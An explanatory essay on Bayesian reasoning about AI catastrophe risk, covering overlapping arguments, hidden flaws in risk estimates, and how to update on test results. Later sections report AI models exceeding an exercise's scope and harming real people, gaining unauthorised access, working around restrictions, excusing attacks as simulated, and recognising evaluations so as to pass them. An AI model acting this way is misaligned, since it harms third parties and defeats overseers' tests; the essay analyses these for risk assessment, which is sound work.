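### Arguments that share premises

Suppose a person with a 5% prior on AI catastrophe hears two arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the arguments are independent, she can multiply the ratios, so her odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, or about 32%. If they are the same argument in different words, her odds rise only to 3:19, or about 14%.

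Most pairs of arguments fall somewhere in between. The general rule is to multiply the first argument's ratio by the ratio the second has for someone who has already taken the first into account:

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first

If the second argument repeats most of the first but adds one new consideration, its ratio might drop from 3 to 1.5. The combined ratio is then 4.5, and the credence is 19%. Expert opinions can overlap in the same way. Two experts who reached their views separately would raise the credence of the listener in the earlier example to 32%, but if they both got their views from the same book, it should stay close to 14%.

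AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a good place to practise this. The ten are:

- competent non-aligned agents: people will build highly competent AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare, and these systems will gain control of the future
- second species: the analogy with humans and other animals
- loss of control via inferiority: people lose control because AI systems are more capable
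- loss of control via speed: people lose control because events move too fast for them
- human non-alignment: people given far more power by AI may want things that others would find catastrophic
- catastrophic tools: AI may help people develop extremely destructive technologies
- powerful black boxes: people will rely on powerful systems that they don't understand
- multi-agent dynamics: competition may lead to outcomes that nobody wants
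- large impacts: AI will change so much that some of the changes could be disastrous
- expert opinion: many experts think the risk is real

If someone gave each of the ten arguments a likelihood ratio of 3, which is fairly weak, and multiplied the ratios, she would get 59,049, and her credence would rise from 5% to 99.97%. But AI Impacts warns that some of the arguments concern the same route to the same catastrophe and differ only in the concepts they use.

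The first four arguments all depend on AI systems becoming better than humans at the things that bring power. If that turned out to be false, all four would be much weaker. The arguments about human non-alignment and catastrophic tools overlap in a different way, because people do the damage in both. Expert opinion overlaps with the other nine arguments, because the experts presumably formed their opinions by thinking about them. Someone who sorted the list into three independent groups, each with a ratio of 3, would get a probability of 59%. Even this is probably too high, because all three groups would still depend on AI becoming very powerful.

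Counterarguments can overlap too. AI Impacts lists the objection that the first argument seems to apply equally to human groups such as corporations, which have not destroyed us. Much the same objection applies to the argument from inferiority, since a large company is more capable than any one person. A sceptic who counted the objection separately against each argument would be double-counting it, and would underestimate the risk as a result.

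She can avoid double counting by asking how much each argument would change her estimate if it were the only one she had heard, and how much it changes her estimate now that she knows the others. If the two answers match for every one of the ten, she is probably treating the arguments as independent.

### Allowing for hidden flaws

Even a single argument can mislead someone who takes its conclusion at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its writers could have made a mistake, so they have estimated only the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound, meaning that its theory, model and calculations are all adequate to its conclusion.

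Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the law of total probability gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is about one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if it is. Out of a billion imaginary worlds, the argument is flawed in a million, and 1,000 of those have a catastrophe. The other 999 million worlds have about one. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from worlds where the argument is flawed.

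Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three kinds. A theory is the general background knowledge, such as the laws of physics. A model applies the theory to the case, and the calculations get a number out of the model. The probability that the argument is sound is then:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Here are examples of each kind of failure:

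- Theory: Lord Kelvin estimated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
- Model: the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

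Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on a particle collider, a safety analysis put the chance that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The analysis did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived countless natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only exist on a planet that has survived, so they would see that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in a safety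 argument doesn't always mean that the danger is greater.

For an argument about AI, the theory might be that highly capable systems will behave like agents pursuing goals. The model might be Carlsmith's six premises, and the calculation would be multiplying their probabilities. The multiplication is unlikely to be wrong, so most of the doubt is about the theory and the model.

Suppose an argument concludes that the probability of catastrophe is 90%. A reader gives its theory a 70% chance of being adequate, its model 75% if the theory is, and its calculations 95%. Together these give P(A) = 50%. If the argument is flawed, she would put the risk at 5%. Her credence should be:

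0.90 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 47.5%

Doubt about the argument has almost halved the risk. But it can also raise a low estimate. Suppose an argument concludes that the probability is 0.1%, and she gives it a 90% chance of being sound. If it is flawed, she would put the risk at 10%. Her credence should be:

0.001 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.09%

This is about eleven times the argument's own figure, although she trusts this argument much more than the other one.

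The formula shows how much confidence an extreme estimate requires. Thorstad's answers to Open Philanthropy's questions multiplied to 0.00002%. For that to be his final credence, the chance of a flaw in his reasoning times the risk given a flaw can't be more than 0.00002%. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the risk given a flaw must be at most 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Similarly, someone whose argument for a high risk has a 20% chance of being flawed can have a final credence above 90% only if the risk given a flaw is above 50%.

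The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this probability is not zero when the argument predicts catastrophe, nor 100% when it predicts safety. It should be roughly the probability the reader would give to catastrophe if she had never heard the argument.

The formula's results can also be expressed as likelihood ratios. The reader who went from 5% to 47.5% changed her credence as much as if she had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 17. If she had trusted the same argument at only 10%, she would have reached 13.5%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3. Using the formula and choosing a lower likelihood ratio are alternative ways to allow for doubt about an argument, so someone who has already lowered the ratio because the argument might be flawed shouldn't discount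 it again with the formula.

One objection is that the formula could justify worrying about anything, since no argument can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the possibilities cancel out. For AI, people have described mechanisms, though a sceptic could say they are too speculative to justify a figure like 10% for P(X | not A).

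Another objection is that the doubt never goes away, since any new argument could also be flawed. But an independent argument can shrink it. Suppose the reader finds a second argument for 0.1%, also with a 90% chance of being sound, and the two would fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are flawed is 1%, so her credence drops from 1.1% to about 0.2%. If both rely on the same assumption about how AI training works, and the doubt is about that assumption, her credence stays at 1.1%.

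### Weighting the inside and outside views

The MTAIR model handles doubt about Carlsmith's argument with a weighted average. The user gives the inside view a weight relative to the outside view. If the weight is 3, the inside view counts three times as much:

P(X) = 3/4 × inside-view estimate + 1/4 × outside-view estimate

This has the same form as the formula for hidden flaws, with the weight of 3/4 in place of P(A) and the outside view in place of P(X | not A). If the outside view is 1%, Carlsmith's 5% becomes 4%, and Soares's 77% becomes 58%. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested weighting the two views equally, which would make these figures 3% and 39%. The choice of weight matters much more to someone with a high inside-view estimate.

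The two formulas differ slightly in meaning, because P(X | not A) is what a person should believe if the argument fails, while an outside view is an estimate from similar cases, whether or not the argument fails. The model's designers discuss five reference classes: new species that displace old ones, earlier arguments about existential risk, claims that some century is the most important in history, long-range forecasts in general, and predictions about transformative technologies. The comparison with new species is about how dangerous AI is, so it makes sense as an alternative estimate. The track record of earlier arguments is mainly about how often such arguments are sound, so it should affect the weight instead. Someone who uses that record to lower both the outside-view estimate and the weight on Carlsmith's argument counts it twice.

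### Estimating whether an argument is sound

Ord and colleagues use published error rates as a rough guide to P(A). One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction rate is only a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. Arguments about future AI are probably much less reliable than these papers, since they rely on abstract concepts and can't be checked by repeating an experiment.

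We can also consider how hard people have looked for a flaw. Suppose a reader starts with P(A) at 50%, and careful critics would find a serious flaw 60% of the time if there were one. If they find nothing, P(A) rises to 71%. If the critics only skimmed the argument and would have found a flaw 10% of the time, it rises to just 53%. "Nobody has found a flaw" is another argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Ord and colleagues recommend appointing a separate team to argue against the assessment, partly because people who want a certain answer tend to find it. This is harder to apply to arguments about AI because critics have claimed to find many flaws, and people disagree about which are real.

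Many sceptics about AI risk cite failed predictions of catastrophe. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. Such failures are a good reason to be wary of confident predictions, but they give less reason to doubt predictions that assign a catastrophe a low probability. An argument that gives a catastrophe a 10% chance also gives a 90% chance that it won't happen, so a single catastrophe failing to occur is weak evidence against the argument.

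Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, but we would observe this however reliable such predictions were, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Treating these failures as evidence that such predictions are unreliable repeats the mistake that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider analysis. Predictions of smaller disasters, such as famines and epidemics, are a better test of reliability.

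Many predictions of disaster also fail because people respond to them. Forecasters call the tendency to overlook this "sleepwalk bias". It often comes from treating a warning about what will happen if nobody acts as a prediction, which has to include the chance that somebody will. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% if nobody responds and 10% if people respond well, and there is a 60% chance that they will. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 26%, about half the risk if nobody responds.

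Sleepwalk bias can also make the record of past warnings look worse than it is. In 1974, chemists warned that certain industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their production. If we count the warning as a failed prediction of disaster, we penalize a sound argument. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a reason to put less weight on the record of failed predictions. It is also a reason to lower estimates that leave out the human response, but not estimates like Carlsmith's, which already include a chance that people will correct the problem.

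Sometimes critics identify a specific possible flaw in an argument, and we can directly estimate how likely it is to be a real flaw. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. It assumes that a superintelligent AI would be better than humans at every kind of thinking, but also that it could have any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. They argue that a system that good at thinking would also be good at ethics, and would realize that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips.

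Häggström (2021) defends the standard case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An AI considering whether to change its goal would judge the change by its current goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, the AI wouldn't switch to protecting ecosystems, because doing so would usually lead to fewer paperclips. It could understand human ethics perfectly well without caring about it.

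Häggström acknowledges that this could be wrong if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks we should give it a probability between 0 and 1, which lowers the risk without removing it.

For example, suppose the Tall Order has a 10% chance of being true, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it is false and 2% if it is true. The risk is not zero in the second case because the true morality might not favour human survival. One of Häggström's examples is a morality that values only pleasure, which might require an AI to replace us with something that feels more of it. The overall risk is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 18.2%. Someone who gave the Tall Order a 90% chance would get 3.8%.

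Häggström concludes that the argument for AI risk survives because the risk is still above zero. This is true but doesn't show much, since almost any risk is above zero. He seems to realize this, adding in a footnote that he doesn't mean a tiny probability and that he puts the risk over the next 100 years at around 10%. The important question is how likely the flaw is, and moral philosophers disagree about all three parts of the Tall Order.

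### Persuasion and soundness

The number of people an argument convinces doesn't necessarily show how much it should count. The Harvard audience that heard Soares's case for AI risk raised its average probability of catastrophe by about six percentage points, roughly the change that a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would produce. Kestin and Soares also compared people by how much they had already heard about the subject, in a table that leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

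| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their probability | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their views the most. A sound argument could have this effect, because newcomers had the most to learn and the others had already taken it into account. But so could an argument with a subtle flaw, because newcomers are the least likely to notice it. The fall among the experts comes from only two people, so we can't use it to decide which explanation is right.

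Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall increase. The ratio compares the hypothesis that people's answers tended to go up with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to go up or down. It is strong evidence that the evening changed people's minds, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

People also became more confident in their answers, and those who raised their probability tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but people who have been persuaded of something false often feel more confident too. Kestin raised counterarguments during his conversation with Soares after the talk, but the audience didn't hear from an equally skilled speaker who thought the risk was low. Such a speaker might have moved them just as far in the other direction.

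To use an audience's reaction as evidence that an argument is sound, we need to know how likely the same reaction would be if the argument were flawed. Suppose 60% of newcomers become more confident in the conclusion after hearing a sound argument, and 50% do after hearing a flawed one from a good speaker. If one newcomer becomes more confident, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a 50% credence that the argument is sound should rise to only about 55%. Researchers could measure these rates by randomly assigning people to hear either a sound argument on a settled question or a version with a hidden mistake. If both versions convinced newcomers equally often but only the sound one convinced experts, we would have reason to consider which experts an argument convinces and ignore its effect on everyone else.

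## Updating on evidence from AI systems

Unlike most arguments, test results and incident reports bring new facts. Turning one of them into a change of credence takes four steps:

1. Name the rival hypotheses.
2. Estimate how probable the observation is under each.
3. Divide one probability by the other to get the likelihood ratio.
4. Correct for selection (why people noticed this observation and not others) and for evidence already counted.

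In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

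Suppose models had a 90% chance of behaving well on a test if training had improved them, and an 85% chance if they had only recognised the test. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so good behaviour barely helps to choose between these explanations. If the models had neither improved nor recognised the test, they might have had a 20% chance of behaving well. The likelihood ratio between improvement and this third hypothesis is 4.5, so good behaviour is decent evidence that the models either improved or recognised the test.

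The second step is hard for a different reason. The forum essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that a person has to understand a hypothesis well enough to reason as if it were true. This is easy when the hypothesis is that a coin is biased, but few people can do it with someone else's theory of how AI will develop.

Selection matters because companies record a huge amount of AI behaviour and the public hears about very little of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models did, and found no others as serious. With that many transcripts, at least one such incident would be 99% likely if the rate were one in 100 million, and practically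 certain if it were one in a million. Hearing that an incident occurred is therefore almost no evidence about which rate is right.

The number of incidents is more informative, since we would expect about five at the lower rate and about 481 at the higher rate. But this inference depends on the search finding nearly all of them, and Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Most of the 481 million transcripts also gave the model little opportunity to do this kind of damage. In AISI's exercise, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, the rate of unsanctioned actions was 21%. That figure is more relevant to what capable systems do when they have the opportunity.

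The four incidents also overlap as evidence. They all happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet even though its instructions said it was offline. Someone who has already updated on one incident should therefore update much less on the other three.

### Expecting to change one's mind

Bayes' rule also limits how a person can expect her credence to change. In the earlier example about an AI system copying itself, the prior was 10%. There was a 24% chance of a finding that would raise it to 25%, and a 76% chance of no finding, which would lower it to 5.3%. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, is the prior:

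0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 10%

This always holds, and is called conservation of expected evidence. Mathematicians call a sequence of credences with this property a martingale:

credence now = expected value of credence later

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that many people violate this condition. They see an impressive new model and become much more worried, although they had expected models to become impressive. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her current estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

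But the model doesn't exist yet and doesn't feel real to her, so she might guess that she would put the risk at only 20% after seeing it. That gives her a credence of 18% today. If she can predict that seeing the model would actually raise her estimate to 50%, and that this would be a reasonable response, she should be more worried now.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself, which is why he later raised his estimate. He had originally put the risk by 2070 at 5% and the chance that advanced AI systems would be possible by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems were possible. He realised he would be more worried than that if he were facing machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion.

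The martingale condition also limits large increases. A person should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that her credence will grow x-fold. If she is at 2%, for example, the chance of ever reaching 4% can be at most a half, since otherwise her expected later credence would exceed 2%. Starting from Thorstad's 0.00002%, the chance of ever reaching 1% can be at most 1 in 50,000. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that her credence will ever drop to 99%.

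This rules out some common attitudes. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a leading journal will publish the case for the risk, and says he will put the risk at 1% if one does. His credence now should be at least 0.1%.

One objection is that later fear may be no more accurate than present calm. A person with a phobia of flying knows she will feel sure of a crash once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to expect one now. Carlsmith accepts this, but says he usually trusts his future self more because he will have more data by then. The condition applies to reasonable responses to evidence, so a person has to judge whether her later worry would be reasonable.

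Another reply is that a good forecast can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. The condition requires the average change to be zero, but the changes don't have to be symmetrical. Suppose a forecaster at 10% has a 95% chance of moving to 9% next year and a 5% chance of jumping to 29%. She can be 95% sure that her credence will fall, yet its expected value is still 10%. Forecasts that an event will happen by a deadline often behave like this, because each year without the event leaves less time for it to happen.

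Estimates can also drift upwards. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will soon see a sign saying so. She therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably survivable could similarly expect to become a little more worried as it approaches. But if her estimate jumps to 50%, either she has learned something surprising or her earlier estimate was wrong.

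A steady drift is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. A better check is to take many of a forecaster's predictions and see whether, for instance, the events she gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

The martingale condition doesn't determine how often a credence should change. The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers a credence that starts at 50% and moves up or down in steps of one percentage point until it reaches 0% or 100%. The final outcome has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25, and each step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, so the average number of steps is 0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500, or almost five a week over ten years. A commenter replied with a case where the only evidence is whether the catastrophe has happened yet. If a 50% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the credence falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in an average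 week, unless the catastrophe happens and it jumps to 100%. Both patterns satisfy the condition, and the right one depends on how evidence arrives.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Suppose a company's prior that a new model is unsafe is 20%, and it gives the model a safety test that safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe models pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe, and 760 of those pass. Of the 200 unsafe models, 60 pass. A pass therefore lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to 60/820, or about 7%.

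Now suppose 90% of the 200 unsafe models recognise the test and pass as often as safe ones. Of these 180 models, 171 pass, along with 6 of the other 20.

| | Unsafe models that pass | Probability of unsafe after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model recognises the test | 60 of 200 | 7% | 78% |
| 90% of unsafe models recognise it | 177 of 200 | 19% | 37% |

A pass is now almost no evidence that a model is safe. A fail is also weaker evidence that it is unsafe, because fewer unsafe models fail while just as many safe models fail by accident.

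Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. If no model recognised the test, ten independent passes would reduce the probability of an unsafe model to about 1 in 400,000. But if 90% of unsafe models recognise it every time, the probability never falls below 180/980, or 18.4%, however many times the model passes. Doctors face a similar problem when a test misses a patient's illness. The same test may well miss it again, so a different kind of test is better.

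*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a coding assistant has a 50% prior probability of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks, passing 1,000 tests reduces the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But this assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. If just 1% of misaligned assistants could recognise every test and behave well in it, the probability of misalignment after 1,000 passes would be about 1%, roughly 200 times higher.

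The 2026 findings show that test awareness is common, but not how much it changes the likelihood ratio. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, for which Anthropic examined the model's internals for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

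Neither percentage should go straight into the table. Anthropic's 43% covers choices of any kind, including ones that made no difference to safety. If it were instead the chance that an unsafe model would recognise the test and pass like a safe one, a pass would lower the probability that the model was unsafe to 13%. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model always recognised tests but behaved the same everywhere, its awareness would not change the likelihood ratio.

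Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave more or less safely when they suspect a test. Upstox reports that Anthropic found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected one. Anthropic called the effect moderate and said it was still learning about important problems, partly by examining the model's internal workings and its behaviour in real use.

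In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could detect tests better than chance. They regard test results as an optimistic upper limit on safety, but they also found that models refused harmful requests less often when the requests were framed as hypothetical, which could make a model look more dangerous in a test than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds of awareness affect behaviour differently, so an overall rate of awareness is a poor guide to behaviour.

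*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. That seems reasonable if the evaluator couldn't estimate how often an unsafe model would have passed. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its safety case is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

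### How much a clean result can show

Even when a model can't recognise a test, a perfect score may be weak evidence about rare behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts and asks whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which would lower a 50% credence in the higher rate to 7%. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the credence falls only to 44%, and if it is one in 100,000, the credence hardly changes.

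A single harmful answer in a test can also support different conclusions, depending on the hypotheses being compared. If the two candidate rates of harmful answers are 0.1% and 0.05%, it favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of 1.54. If they are 1% and 0.5%, it favours the lower rate, because a test at the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers on average. But if the question is whether the model can produce such an answer at all, one reproducible example practically settles it.

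Kaur concludes that better testing often helps more than a larger benchmark. Suppose a skilled team could get 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones to behave harmfully. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, about the same as for a clean result on 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the team could get 90% of both kinds to behave harmfully, its failure would not be evidence either way.

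No one has measured these percentages for a model capable of taking over. Researchers can train a small model to misbehave and measure how often a test catches it, but they have to assume that a much more capable model would behave similarly.

### What incidents are evidence for

An incident can strongly support one claim about AI and barely affect another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server, or reached data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish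 its task. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some cases.

Here are some illustrative probabilities for seeing incidents like these:

| Hypothesis | If true | If false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems often work around restrictions that block a task | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| Some current AI systems secretly pursue long-term goals | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |

The incidents would raise a 50% credence in the first hypothesis to 86%, but a 5% credence in the second to only 5.8%. The likelihood ratio for the second hypothesis should arguably be below 1, because a system hiding its goals would have reason to avoid breaking rules over something as minor as a web form.

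The effect on the estimated risk of existential catastrophe is also small. Suppose someone puts that risk at 6% if systems often work around restrictions and 4% if they don't. When her credence in the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 86%, her estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 5.7%. She would need a larger difference between the 6% and the 4% to justify a larger change.

The AISI incident is harder to interpret, because Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. If it was honestly mistaken, the incident is evidence more of poor judgement than of a willingness to harm people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this by recreating the exercise in simulation. The model gave invalid reasons for thinking the people weren't real, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said,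 when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

This seems considerably less likely if the model was mistaken than if it was making excuses. If the probabilities were 20% and 60% respectively, the likelihood ratio would be 3 in favour of excuses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's answer to a direct question may not match the reasoning it uses during a long task. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures even when a model says it is in a simulation. They found similar problems in models from other companies, so the cause is probably not unique to Anthropic's training.

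### Gradual progress and older theories of risk

Observations can also count against theories of AI risk. *Bayesian updating in real life* describes a common criticism that Yudkowsky's theories once seemed plausible but fit badly with how language models have behaved and how gradually they have improved. Critics think this evidence should have made him less confident.

To see how the criticism works, suppose a person gives equal credence to a theory that AI will become dangerous in a sudden leap and a theory that it will improve gradually. She thinks the progress so far had a 20% chance under the sudden theory and an 80% chance under the gradual one. Her credence in a sudden leap therefore falls from 50% to 20%. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% with a sudden leap and 10% without one, her overall estimate drops from 20% to 14%.

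A defender can reply that the older theories are mainly about systems smarter than humans and imply little about earlier systems. If gradual progress so far had a 60% chance under the sudden theory, her credence in it would fall only to 43%, and her estimate of the risk to 18.6%. Choosing between 20% and 60% for that chance requires knowing what the theory implied before language models existed, which is why the essay emphasizes understanding the hypotheses.

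The essay also warns critics against counting the same surprise more than once. If a theory implied that training on human feedback would work badly for controlling a model like GPT-4, the method's success counts against the theory. But once that method had worked, the success of another way of adjusting the model's behaviour was probably unsurprising under any theory, so it adds little further evidence.

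Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". But if a theory predicts nothing about present systems, neither alarming nor reassuring incidents can be evidence about whether it is true. Gradual progress seems to be good evidence against a sudden leap from weak systems to powerful ones, but it is much weaker evidence about whether more capable systems will have the goals their makers intended.

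### Models that may be too simple

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) argues that mathematical models simple enough to analyse may be uninformative about whether AI would cause human extinction. Researchers might turn to such models because nobody can safely test the question by experiment. The paper considers the hypothesis that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true.

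One analogy involves a rocket aimed straight at the Moon. Bob says the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still can't test his argument, however accurate the model is in other respects.

The argument for extinction has four main steps: people will specify their values imperfectly, a system with an imperfect goal will have reason to disrupt its surroundings for resources, extreme disruption will kill everyone, and restrictions won't stop a powerful enough system. A model that tests this argument has to include surroundings that the system can take apart, an outcome that represents extinction, and realistic ways for restrictions to fail. It also can't represent harm as a button that the system either presses or doesn't. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, and experts may not be able to work out the best strategy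 in a model that meets them all. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which could itself be dangerous.

A model that leaves out the way a catastrophe would happen will give the same result whether or not the danger is real. That result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even if it is reassuring, it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. An alarming result deserves similar caution if the model leaves out the ways people could prevent a catastrophe.

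This is a good argument against relying on toy models of the whole problem, but it doesn't show that the risk is beyond scientific study. Kovarik and colleagues themselves allow that researchers could split the question into smaller parts and study each with a manageable model. Research on one part could change the overall estimate without a model of extinction. If it raised Carlsmith's probability for alignment difficulty from 40% to 60%, and his probabilities for the other premises stayed the same, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%.

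They also say that a simulation too complicated to solve mathematically could still be useful for experiments. Meteorologists learn a great deal from weather simulations they can't solve exactly, but they can check their forecasts against the next day's weather. AI researchers have no past AI takeovers to check their simulations against. Researchers can therefore learn more from experiments about the early steps of the argument than about whether people could stop a system much more capable than any tested so far.

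## Finding observations that would settle disagreements

Two people who disagree about AI risk can ask what each would believe if some earlier event happened. Their answers may show whether a test result due in a few years would reduce their disagreement. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's credence in the main claim. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed ways to find cruxes and measure how good they are.

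### What a conditional forecast reveals

METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of the institute's questions, written in 2023, is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the answers of a worried participant under the alias Yael, who put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 22.9%, the chance of a yes at 31.5%, and the risk if the answer is yes at 30.5%.

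Dividing the odds after a yes by the odds before it gives Yael's likelihood ratio, which is about 1.5. Bayes' rule also gives the two probabilities behind that ratio:

P(yes | catastrophe) = 0.305 × 0.315 / 0.229 = 42%

P(yes | no catastrophe) = 0.695 × 0.315 / 0.771 = 28%

Yael didn't state either number, but a critic can now dispute them directly. The sceptics' median answers were a 1% chance of a yes, and a rise in risk from 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes. These imply a yes in 10% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and 1% of the others, which is a likelihood ratio of about 10. The typical sceptic would therefore treat a yes as stronger evidence than Yael would, but thinks a yes is much less likely than she does, even in worlds that end in catastrophe.

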